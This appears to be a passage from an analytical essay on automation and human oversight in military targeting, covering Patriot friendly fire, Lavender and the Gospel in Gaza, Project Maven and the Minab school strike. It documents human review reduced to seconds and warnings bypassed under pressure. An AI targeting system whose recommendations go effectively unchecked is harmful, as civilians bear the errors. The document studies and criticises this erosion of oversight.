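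Hawley uses this to argue more broadly that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is a "de facto fully automated system". A veto matters only if the crew can tell when to use it. Suppose the computer reports 11 missiles, but two are friendly planes. A crew that approves firing at all 11 gets the same result as no crew. A crew that refuses two at random will probably let through two real missiles and still shoot down both planes. To do better, operators must know what kinds of mistakes the computer makes and how to check for them in time.

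The Tornado shootdown supports this argument. By the British account, the crew decided to fire. But they had little training in spotting false alarms and acted on the computer's classification. The same reasoning applies to a visa officer who follows a red rating or a developer who clicks through approval prompts.

Hawley's argument also casts doubt on training as a solution. He writes that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone who supervises a nearly autonomous weapon, and that in many respects it is unreasonable to expect reliable supervision. He doesn't oppose automation, however, because he thinks operators who intervene too much during a large missile attack could be overwhelmed.

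### Was the software to blame?

*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) looks for the cause much earlier, in how the military buys software. The military usually specifies what it wants, has a contractor design and build the software, and tests it near the end. Engineers call this the waterfall model because work flows in one direction. By the time soldiers try the system and find problems, it is too late or too expensive to change the basic design.

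Ding argues that this process makes accidents more likely because it produces confusing controls, gives developers fewer chances to learn how people will use the system, and leaves known faults in place. His example of the second problem is from 1991, when a Patriot failed to stop a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. The software tracked missiles less precisely after running for a long time without a restart. Specialists had already written a correction, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the system for that long.

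His main example of confusing controls is the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship with the automated Aegis combat system. On July 3, 1988, the ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian fighter. Aegis correctly showed that the plane was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking plane might. The official investigations mainly blamed human error.

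Ding points to the design of the screen, which showed the plane's altitude but not whether the plane was climbing or descending. To find out, operators had to subtract readings taken at different times, during a battle in which they had about four minutes to decide. In the 1970s, Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had argued for adding an indicator. He recalled that the Navy gave its feedback on the software specification in a single meeting of a few hours. The official report on the shootdown mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA.

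The design may have had another problem. By one reconstruction, the computer gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to an American plane that was landing. Crew members who asked about the old number would then have heard, correctly, that the plane was descending. Ding says the system should at least have alerted them to the change.

Among the Patriot cases, this argument is strongest for the Tornado. Narrower criteria, based on the weapons Iraq had, might have prevented the misclassification without asking the crew to hesitate when facing a possible missile. Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have helped much, because they would have had little time or information to overrule the computer.

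That is less convincing for the F/A-18. An officer who understood that "ready" meant "fire" in automatic mode would probably have given a different order. A clear warning on the screen could also have worked, so better training and better software were both possible remedies. Neither would have fixed the Tornado's IFF or supplied the missing radio equipment.

Ding and Hawley disagree less than this contrast suggests. Ding relies heavily on Hawley's research, and Hawley also criticizes the one-way development process. Ding has less evidence that a different process would be safer. It comes mainly from the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, when engineers repaired flight-planning software within 12 hours with help from its users. That is encouraging, but it was a single operation, and unlike Patriot, the software didn't fire missiles.

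If Ding is right, Patriot's problem was that its future operators had too little say in what was automated. Procurement officials and contractors made those decisions, and crews had to cope with the remaining tasks.

The Navy made a similar mistake in December 2024, when the USS *Gettysburg* mistook an American F/A-18 returning from a mission over Yemen for a missile and shot it down (The Washington Times, 2025).

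### Which checkpoints lasted

After the second shootdown, the military still allowed automatic mode, but the Air Force, which controlled Patriot units in the war, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles, so nobody found out what harm the restriction might have done. Similar limits were still in force when he wrote in 2017, which makes this the longest-lasting checkpoint in the case.

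The changes to training were weaker. The Army accepted that the system could be wrong. It added situations like those of 2003 to its courses and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. It also increased oversight of firing decisions. But it didn't make training much longer, and its personnel system still moved people to other jobs before they became highly skilled.

Little had changed in practice. In 2005 and 2006 the Army prepared a unit for an early test of new software meant to fix the problems of the Iraq war. Hawley reports that the unit completed its scheduled training without reaching the required performance, and that during the test it made friendly-fire errors like those in Iraq. The request to release the software mostly left out these human problems.

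Part of the reason was bureaucratic. If a test found an equipment fault, the program's managers had to produce a plan to fix it, and the Army's independent evaluator tracked their progress. But if the test showed that crews needed better training, the evaluator could tell the training commands but judged it had no authority to make them act. Operator training can work as a checkpoint only if someone can hold back the system until crews meet the standard.

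The military also requires "positive human control" over such weapons. Hawley writes that nobody has clearly defined the term, and that officials treat the requirement as met even if it means little more than "a warm body" at the controls. In 2017, fourteen years after the shootdowns, crews testing new Patriot software were still making the same kinds of mistakes, especially when the test departed from its script.

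## Israel's target recommendation systems in Gaza

Israeli intelligence officers who chose targets in Gaza in late 2023 were often looking at private houses, so they had more time to decide than a Patriot crew facing a possible incoming missile. But one officer says he spent about 20 seconds on each person, because commanders wanted more targets and had approved the wide use of an AI system called Lavender. The Israeli military denies using AI this way.

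### One system for buildings, another for people

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other sites to attack, and Lavender scores people. In *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, Abraham (2024) reports that the system gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. The score expresses how likely the person is to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.

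The computer scientist Rainer Rehak, who has studied Lavender with the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock, explains how it works in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). The military has data on a small number of confirmed militants and on many people whose status it doesn't know. The software looks for traits the confirmed militants share, then scores everyone else by how closely they match those traits. In a 2021 book, the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, suggests clues for a similar system, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.

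Officers then choose the score at which someone becomes a target. If they lower it from 80 to 75, a person who scores 77 becomes a target, although nobody has learned anything new about them.

### What the officers and the military say

Most of what outsiders know comes from anonymous officers. Six spoke to Abraham, and seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence spoke to +972 Magazine for *‘A mass assassination factory’*, its 2023 report on the Gospel. The Guardian also published the Lavender testimony, but it got it from +972 (Fortune, 2024), so the two reports aren't independent.

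The Israeli military rejects the central claims. IDF (2024), an Israel Defense Forces statement updated in October 2026, describes the Gospel as a tool that suggests which sites an analyst should research. It calls Lavender a database that cross-references existing intelligence, not a list of people the military may attack. It says an analyst must examine each target independently, an authorized intelligence officer must approve it, and a commander decides whether to strike. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

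That denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's AI center. In a recording Abraham obtained, the officer described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said his team ranked the results and set a threshold. He didn't name Lavender, and he stressed that people made the final decisions.

Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of the Israeli military's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, but said it couldn't document when and where the military used them.

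### Running out of targets

The demand for faster targeting began before the war. Officers told +972 Magazine that in 2014 and 2021 the air force had run out of targets with military value after a few weeks or less. In 2019 the army set up a target division with hundreds of staff and AI tools. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the military, said that the military had previously produced 50 targets in Gaza in some years, and that the new system produced 100 a day in 2021. One member of the division said its staff felt judged by how many targets they generated.

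The magazine's figures show how much faster the military attacked in 2023:

| Operation | Days | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, to November 10 | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

On October 7, 2023, Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel and abducted about 240. About two days into the war that followed, the head of the military told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000. When told that the army didn't have that many approved targets, he replied, "I don't care about targets." The opinion article *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) takes this exchange from the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth.

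The army also changed whom it would attack. According to Abraham's sources, it had previously allowed only senior militants to be bombed in their homes, after officers had checked each one's role, address and movements. Now it allowed every member of Hamas's military wing to be bombed at home. The list of targets grew from a few dozen names to tens of thousands, most of them junior members whom Israel hadn't routinely tracked.

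About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They found that it had marked about 90% of them correctly, and the army approved its wide use. Until then, Lavender had only assisted officers. Afterward, the sources say, officers had to treat its identification of a junior militant almost as an order.

A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, checking only that the target was a man. Hamas's military wing has no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. A man whom Lavender had marked by mistake would pass this check. Strikes still required an estimate of how many civilians they would kill, but the army had partly automated that too.

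### What a 10% error rate means

Four of Abraham's sources said Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. If 10% were errors, about 3,700 of them weren't militants. This isn't an estimate of how many people the army killed by mistake, because it didn't attack everyone on the list. B. said that 37,000 was the peak, and that the number changed with the threshold.

The sample was probably large enough to estimate the average error rate. If staff checked 300 people and found 30 errors, the true rate at that time was probably between about 7% and 13%, or roughly 2,500 to 5,000 people in a list of 37,000. But checking a sample doesn't show which people outside it were misidentified. Individual review is meant to find those errors, and the staff who checked the sample had just shown that it could catch mistakes.

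The result also applied only to the threshold in force when they took the sample. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower scores. Suppose 20,000 people score above the original threshold and 10% of them are errors, and that a lower threshold adds 17,000 people, of whom 30% are errors. The list then contains 2,000 + 5,100 = 7,100 errors, or 19%, although the software is the same. (These rates are invented.)

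The staff may also have counted people in the sample who were not fighters as correct results. Abraham reports that they checked for affiliation with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government and employed police and civil defense workers. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included some of these workers, which would make the system more likely to mark civilians with similar habits.

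Israel's estimate of Hamas's size also gives reason to doubt the 90% figure. According to +972 Magazine, Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. If Lavender was right about 90% of 37,000 people, it found 33,300 militants. Those would have to include every Hamas member in Israel's estimate and 3,300 members of Islamic Jihad, which is possible but unlikely. More likely, the estimate was too low or the army sometimes counted a wider group of people as operatives, as B. said it did.

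### Workload, orders and the officers themselves

Workload explains part of the delegation. A former military leader quoted in a Washington Post investigation, reprinted by the NZ Herald, said image recognition could cut a week's work to 30 minutes. One of Abraham's sources said there was no time in war to build a case against every target, so the army accepted the AI's margin of error for junior militants.

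But the army created this workload by choosing to pursue tens of thousands of junior militants, whereas an insurer can't choose how many claims arrive. The army could also have spent longer on each file. At half an hour each, 100 officers working ten hours a day could have reviewed all 37,000 in about 19 days. At 20 seconds each, a single officer working the same hours could do it in three weeks. Half an hour might still have been far too little for the old checks, but it would have allowed officers to do more than confirm that the target was a man.

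B. said officers were "constantly being pressured" by management for more targets and that "they really shouted at us". Officers lowered the threshold when they had too few targets, a shortage that was the opposite of a normal backlog, in which there are too many cases to process.

Some staff supported the change or went further than their orders. B. trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another officer, acting "totally of my own accord" because the number of attacks had fallen, added about 1,200 people to "Where's Daddy?", a tracking system that alerted officers when a marked person entered the family home. That looks like staff demand, although the officer may have been responding to the same pressure from above. Other sources were critical, and one called the junior militants "garbage targets".

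The accounts contain little evidence that vendors pushed the army to adopt these systems. The closest thing to a seller was the commander of Unit 8200, whose book described people as a "bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, but he belonged to the organization that would use the systems. The accounts also contain no claim that the army automated to keep up with another army.

### Did trust grow, or did the standard fall?

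B.'s description sounds at first like trust creep. He told Abraham that officers initially checked the machine's output for mistakes, then relied on it once they saw that it was usually right and had "proven itself."

Trust creep, however, depends on people not noticing errors, and the army had found that about one in ten people the system identified was a mistake. Commanders approved it anyway. Another source said that officers treated mistakes "statistically", proceeding without being sure about a particular person because the results were acceptable on average. Accepting more errors was a policy decision, and it came before much of the loosening of individual review.

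Showing reviewers the errors they had missed might have made them more careful, but it wouldn't have changed the minds of commanders who had already seen the error rate and accepted it. The policy also based the amount of checking on the target's military importance. One source thought it worth an officer's time to verify a senior commander but not a junior militant, even though a mistake would be equally bad for the person wrongly marked in either case.

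The system's performance played some part, because wide use followed a measurement of its accuracy. Few of the civilian organizations in earlier cases had such a measurement. But if accuracy had been the main reason for using the system, the army should have become more cautious when it lowered the threshold and the list began to include police and civil defense workers. According to B., the army lowered the threshold because it needed more targets.

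### The limits commanders loosened

Officers told the Guardian that before October 7 several people would discuss an individual target and a legal adviser would sign off, according to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*. Together with the two +972 investigations, their testimony describes these changes:

| Checkpoint | Earlier practice | Reported practice early in the war |
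|---|---|---|
| Rank of a person the army could bomb at home | Senior militants | Any member of Hamas's military wing |
| Confirming who the person was | Case-by-case checks, with legal sign-off | For junior militants, a check that the target was male |
| Civilian deaths allowed per junior militant | None | Up to 15 or 20, later 5, then higher again |
| Warning strike on the roof | Often used before bombing a building | Not used "where there is an enemy" |

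The air force's chief of staff, Omer Tishler, publicly confirmed the last change. The evidence for the other changes is testimony that attributes them to the army without naming the commanders responsible. An officer whom Abraham calls A. said the army's international law department had given "sweeping approval" for the higher limits on civilian deaths. If so, lawyers still had to approve strikes, but they were approving a category of them in advance instead of considering individual targets as they once had. The IDF denies this too, saying its procedures require a separate assessment of expected civilian harm for each strike.

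The limit on civilian deaths per strike probably mattered more than Lavender's accuracy. Suppose the army bombs 100 homes, each containing one man marked by Lavender and ten civilians, and everyone inside dies. If Lavender is right 90% of the time, the strikes kill 90 militants and 1,010 civilians. If it is always right, they kill 100 militants and 1,000 civilians. Perfect accuracy would therefore spare ten civilians, while a limit of five civilian deaths per strike would prevent all 100 strikes.

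A lower limit seems to have restrained attacks until the people with authority over it raised it. When the limit fell from 15 to five after the first week, B. said, it became "really difficult for us to attack", because officers couldn't bomb a house if the whole family was home. "Then they raised the number again," B. said.

Abraham's sources said that by April 2024 the army had stopped generating large numbers of junior targets for attacks on homes. They attributed this to American pressure, and said the tracking software no longer worked well because people had fled their homes. An officer called E. said the main reason was to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. None of them said the army stopped because of Lavender's errors.

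E. also said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two. If that is right, much of it happened before the sample check, and the 90% figure may have justified a practice already under way. Another source said the list of people to track expanded weeks later, after ground troops had entered Gaza. The two may have worked in different units, but their disagreement makes it hard to say how many strikes depended on the wide approval of Lavender.

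### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Human Toll in Gaza* (Crawford, 2025) records that in September 2025 a United Nations inquiry found Israel responsible for genocide in Gaza. Israel rejects the finding, which concerns the war as a whole and doesn't establish how officers used Lavender or how long they spent on each target.

Woodcock and Rehak argue in a June 2026 paper that the use of Lavender leads to systematic violations of international humanitarian law. Rehak's account of the data behind the system draws on investigative journalism, so the paper adds legal and technical analysis more than new evidence about how targeting was carried out. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a comparison of AI systems used by states, likewise repeats the 10% error rate.

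Abraham and Szor's *‘NAZA’* (2026) introduces their documentary about the killing of civilians in Gaza, which is named after the Israeli army's acronym for collateral damage. The film includes 24 insiders from the Israeli military, according to Oslobođenje's *Novi dokumentarac o tajnim izraelskim sistemima za masovna ubistva civila u Gazi* (2026). The original report had six, so the accounts are now harder to dismiss as the complaints of a few officers. But Abraham worked on both projects, and some of the same people may appear in each.

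The military could settle much of the dispute by releasing the results of the sample check, its changes to the threshold, and the times officers opened and approved each file. No inquiry appears to have published these records.

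## Project Maven and the US military's targeting software

The US military also has software that recommends targets, and several officers behind it have described their work under their own names. Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to help analysts get through drone video. On the first day of the war with Iran, in February 2026, the military used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. An American missile also hit a primary school that day and killed more than 100 children.

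### More video than anyone could watch

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the military had more drone cameras than trained analysts, and some drones filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. CSIS cites the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, who said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. At that rate, keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts (85 × 365).

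Software that labels vehicles in video nobody was watching doesn't take a decision away from anyone. It resembles the first stage in the claims office, where the system only sorts the files. In DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer and a former leader of Project Maven, gives another reason for using such software. When people stare at a screen for 16 hours a day, he said, "they get tired, they get distracted, they miss things".

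The first demand came from management. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel who had worked in intelligence, persuaded the deputy secretary of defense, Bob Work, to concentrate on AI, and in 2017 Work put him in charge of the team that ran Project Maven. Probasco (2024) tells this history in *Building the Tech Coalition*, using interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors. Part of the team's purpose was to use AI to "maintain advantages over increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". This states competition as a motive more clearly than anything in the Israeli accounts, but it is only the reason the leaders gave, and it doesn't show that a rival's progress forced any particular step.

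### Exercises every 90 days

The Army first gave the project to an intelligence brigade. Cukor wanted to connect intelligence with the units that fire weapons, and he found allies in the 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys to crises at short notice. General Michael Kurilla championed the idea there, and Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, an artillery officer, ran the work.

From 2020 the corps held exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers practiced finding possible targets, ruling out unlawful ones, ranking the rest and assigning them to firing units. The exercises started with simulations and ended with live rounds fired at practice targets. Developers rebuilt the software in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises, so everyone soon found out whether a change worked. For example, when soldiers noticed that an algorithm did worse as the weather changed, they worked with the developers to improve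 it.

By the time of Probasco's study, about 20 people using Maven could match the performance of an Iraq War targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US military history.

Most of the saving probably came from gathering data rather than from making decisions. Cukor said in 2026 that before this software, people spent 97% of their time getting the data together and only 3% analyzing it, which is a little under two minutes of each hour. If software does all the gathering, commanders can have an analyst spend the whole hour on one target, or spend the same time as before on each of 33 targets.

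The corps's leaders tended to emphasize speed. Kurilla judged the project by how efficiently it handled targets, and Army leaders hope that firing units will one day make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions not to fire. If 20 people shared those decisions equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That is longer than the 20 seconds that B., the Israeli officer, said he spent on each man marked by Lavender, but nobody would be free to check a colleague's work. The comparison with the Iraq war does not include error rates for either cell, so it is better evidence about speed and staffing than about accuracy.

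### From a yellow box to the budget

The system then began to handle the steps after finding a target. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, computer vision draws a yellow box around a possible target in live video. A user selects the target, and an algorithm ranks the aircraft or other forces that could strike it, based on limits such as time, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result in the same program. Stanley said people had previously moved this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

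Maven's main contractor, the data company Palantir, added language models to the system. Analysts can ask them questions in ordinary language, get summaries of documents or request possible courses of action. In November 2024, Palantir announced a partnership to bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks, though a dispute over limits on Claude's use later put its place in Maven in doubt. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which ran part of Maven, said in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* that such models made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Together, these gains would make targeting 50 times as fast, but the figures are one person's estimate.

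By September 2026 the Pentagon was also using Maven for logistics, supply chains, budgets and the readiness of its forces, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. One reason was that the Iran war showed planners they needed a better picture of their munitions over the next 90 days. Once a command's data is in one program, it is probably easier to add another use to it than to build another system. At the Dutch grants office, standard categories for printing letters similarly made it easier to automate the decisions.

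In the process the Pentagon describes, a person still orders each strike. Maven now does many more kinds of work, but formally it still only makes recommendations. How much the person ordering a strike actually decides depends on the time and information they have.

### Soldiers, generals and Palantir

Probasco calls Maven Smart System a "user/warfighter-driven innovation", but not all the soldiers were keen at first. One said of the early attempts to use AI for artillery that it "don't work". The soldiers changed their minds as they gained experience, and later they switched off algorithms when they noticed that accuracy had fallen. Their use of the system depended on how well it worked, which is good evidence that people delegate more because a system has improved.

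They didn't start the project, however. The users who drove it included a colonel and a general, so much of the demand came from management, at the level of a single corps. The corps also depended on people further up, including Work, who provided the money and political protection. Probasco writes that the operators couldn't have succeeded without the Pentagon's support. Because she set out to learn from a success, her interviews can't show whether other units tried Maven and lost interest.

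Other parts of the military did adopt Maven. In May 2025 the NGA's director said it had more than 20,000 active users, over twice as many as in January. That month the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract by $795 million, to nearly $1.3 billion. A defense official said in DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* that the military's regional and functional commands were using the software more, and that the increase was a response to "this growing demand". An Army official described the increase as preparation for "future demand" and said nobody had yet decided to buy anything. The ceiling is the most the Pentagon can spend under the contract, so raising it reflects managers' expectations as much as users' requests.

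Some of the larger growth figures come from Palantir, which says the number of users has doubled every six months for more than two years. CSIS extrapolates from the figure of 20,000 users at this rate to reach about 80,000 in 2026. The NGA's numbers for early 2025 imply growth at least that fast, so Palantir's claim is plausible for that period. But, as with the office surveys, user counts don't measure how much users delegate.

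On March 9, 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a "program of record", a permanent program with its own place in the budget, by the end of September. The Pentagon planned to spend more than $240 million in fiscal 2026 on the budget line that pays for command software like Maven. For fiscal 2027 it asked for more than $2 billion, including over $1.5 billion to give more people access to Maven, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027*.

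Staff may well have welcomed the order. Northern Command called it a chance to use Maven more widely, and Probasco told DefenseScoop she thought the system was growing "because people like it". But an eightfold budget increase does far more than meet existing requests for licenses. Future growth in users will be weaker evidence of staff demand, much as Claude Code's usage data became harder to interpret after Anthropic changed the default.

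The sellers also played a part in this. At least 21 companies helped build the system, and some worked on it before they had a contract, or at a loss. Probasco takes this as a sign that they cared about the mission and the technical problems, and her interviews support this view. But unpaid work is also a common way to win customers, whatever the motives behind it. Palantir began as one contractor among many and became the main one. Its engineers worked alongside soldiers in exercises and on deployments, teaching them to use the software and collecting their complaints, which makes it hard to separate the help from the selling.

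### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. A letter from senators, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), cites reports of at least 175 deaths, including about 120 children, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had provisionally found the United States responsible, and that outdated targeting data might have caused the mistake.

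The school had once been part of a compound belonging to the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base on one site. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. In images from December 2025, people appear to be playing in the yard. These details come from *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (Yuan, 2026), in which the Chinese state news agency Xinhua recounts CNN's reporting.

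The military had several chances to notice the change:

- In 2019 an analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, and nobody updated its entry. This account comes from The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes an investigation by the Los Angeles Times.
- Before the war, warnings in the military's databases indicated that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency", two sources told CNN, according to Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.
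- Commanders could have ordered "target vetting", an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. One former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip this on the first day of a campaign. It isn't clear whether anyone ordered it.
- Reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the last day or two before the strike. If something had seemed wrong, they could have asked for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images.

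Yuan reports that just before the war and for weeks after it began, Pentagon leaders kept telling lower-ranking officers to supply targets quickly. Analysts couldn't update every entry in time, so they started with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that posed the most direct threat to American forces. They left many lower-priority entries unchanged, including the school's, and some of these contained information that was ten years old.

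The analysts were sensible to start with the most dangerous targets. The problem was that commanders also approved targets the analysts hadn't reached. A warning that information is out of date is a safeguard only if someone must resolve it before the strike. Here, the people in a hurry could apparently waive it themselves.

### Whether people or software were at fault

Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that human error caused the strike. The site was probably on a list of targets that the military had compiled over decades. The sources said AI mostly helped to identify unknown or moving targets, and this one was neither. Software might even have caught the error, since closely comparing satellite images or doing a simple web search could have revealed the school. Lawfare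 similarly argues that the problem was a "deeply flawed decision-making process" rather than AI's involvement in it.

This explanation of the wrong entry in the database is persuasive. The analyst's note dates from before the first Scarlet Dragon exercise, and seven years is enough time to correct a label. The main target database was built in the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in changes, and its automated replacement is years late. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

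It is less persuasive as an explanation of the strike, because the software affected how many targets the military could hit. CSIS describes the 1,000 targets of the first day as ten times what had been possible without Maven. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts have time to recheck 100 targets before a war starts. That covers every target if the military can strike only 100 on the first day, but if software lets it strike 1,000 with the same number of analysts, 900 go unchecked. If 1 in 300 of those 900 is a civilian site, the military will hit three civilian sites even though the software has made no errors.

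At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting could move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Albergotti, who blames people for the Minab strike, also worries that reviewers won't keep up or will give in to pressure to approve targets without enough time to check them. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that the strike can't be dismissed as a blameless mistake, because the military has a duty to take all feasible precautions.

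The lack of time was also partly a choice, because the United States and Israel decided when the war would begin, and the leaders who wanted targets quickly could have accepted a shorter list. As in Gaza, commanders created much of the workload that then seemed to justify skipping checks. Trust creep explains little here, since the commanders reportedly had explicit warnings that the information was old.

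Maven's role in choosing the school as a target is still unclear. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, which suggests it did more than find moving vehicles. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He is probably right, but this leaves Maven's role largely unresolved, since a human also made the final decision to fire on the British Tornado.

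The Minab strike may lead the military to delegate more to AI. Some targeting experts want AI to compare target lists with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to examine. Such a check could well have found the school. But commanders had already shown they were willing to bypass warnings, so the check would need a rule that an unresolved flag stops the strike.

### An inquiry still unpublished

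The military usually reviews a strike in three stages. Within a week of the Minab strike, it had completed the first two, which indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third, Defense Intelligence Agency analysts normally go through all the relevant images and other intelligence. Cohen's sources told him that nobody had ordered the third stage as of early July. They thought leaders were trying to limit the damage, because a similar review in 2025 had contradicted President Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. But a US official said an independent investigation had replaced the third stage.

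In April, the investigators submitted their findings to Central Command, which runs the war. The official said the delay since then came from a need to look further into failures that went back years. Meanwhile, according to Cohen's sources, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the people involved in the strike had told investigators. Other commanders were still launching strikes on Iran and could have used that information to avoid repeating the mistake.

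In their letter of July 13, the senators demanded the complete investigation, and on July 24 the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) published another letter, about a school's inclusion on lists of supposedly verified targets. Trump told Fox News that he didn't think there could be a conclusive report. The Pentagon still hadn't published the inquiry by October 23, according to EconoTimes, although a United Nations mission had by then reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

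This secrecy makes it harder to judge how trustworthy Maven is. A unit that hears only how many targets it helped to strike will think better of it than one that also hears which targets were mistakes.

### Google leaves and Palantir arrives

The first outside checkpoint on Project Maven was a protest by employees of Google, an early partner, against the company's part in military AI. Google withdrew in 2018 after the protest, but Palantir stepped in shortly afterwards and the Pentagon carried on with the project. This is one of the clearest cases of displacement among the organizations considered so far.

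Google's withdrawal may have delayed Project Maven a little and changed what the software became, since Palantir built the interface and workflow tools that soldiers now use. Google later returned to such work, and by 2026 it, OpenAI and SpaceX had all agreed to provide their technology on the Pentagon's classified networks.

### The 18-month approval

Officials must examine a system's security and grant it an "authority to operate" before the military can run it on its networks. Stanley said in September 2026 that getting from the Pentagon's first call for proposals to this authority "could be 18 months". That is as long as six of the 18th Airborne Corps's development cycles. He called the approvals one of the "clear bottlenecks", which suggests that they slow the spread of new tools.

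The corps' main contractor set up separate areas on an unclassified network so that new companies could start work quickly. Developers could improve their software there without first passing every check for classified systems. The Pentagon is now testing AI to speed up the approvals.

Feinberg's memo also moved responsibility for Maven's security approval from the NGA to the Pentagon's research and engineering office. The same office was supposed to help steer Maven's transition to a permanent program, and it could change the deadlines if a task threatened to disrupt delivery to the troops. A single office can coordinate the work better, but it will be under pressure to approve a system it has orders to deliver. One former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that the rush had probably left security flaws.

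Even a strict security approval wouldn't have protected the school in Minab, because security reviewers check whether an enemy could break into the system or steal its data, not whether a building in the target database is still a naval base.

### Directive 3000.09

Probasco names Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, as a primary policy on the military's use of AI. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It allows autonomous weapons, but senior officials must approve most of them before development and again before use.

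The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Maven as the Pentagon describes it doesn't meet that definition, because a person chooses the target and orders the strike. The extra approval would therefore probably not apply, even if the software found the target and ranked the weapons, and the person had only a minute to agree.

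As with New York's hiring law, an organization can delegate a lot before it reaches the legal threshold. The directive's standard of "appropriate" judgment is nearly as vague as the "positive human control" that Hawley complained about in Patriot, and the directive sets no minimum time or evidence for approving a target. It may still have discouraged the Pentagon from removing the person from the decision altogether. Albergotti found no sign that the military or Palantir wanted to do that. However, people who know Palantir's plans told him that the company expects language models to do more, and he mentions autonomous targeting decisions as one possibility.

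### The people who checked for civilian harm

After years of heavy civilian casualties in Iraq, Afghanistan and elsewhere, the Pentagon set up a program called Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth polled top commanders in 2025 about cutting the program, and cut it even though all of them said he should keep it intact. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026).

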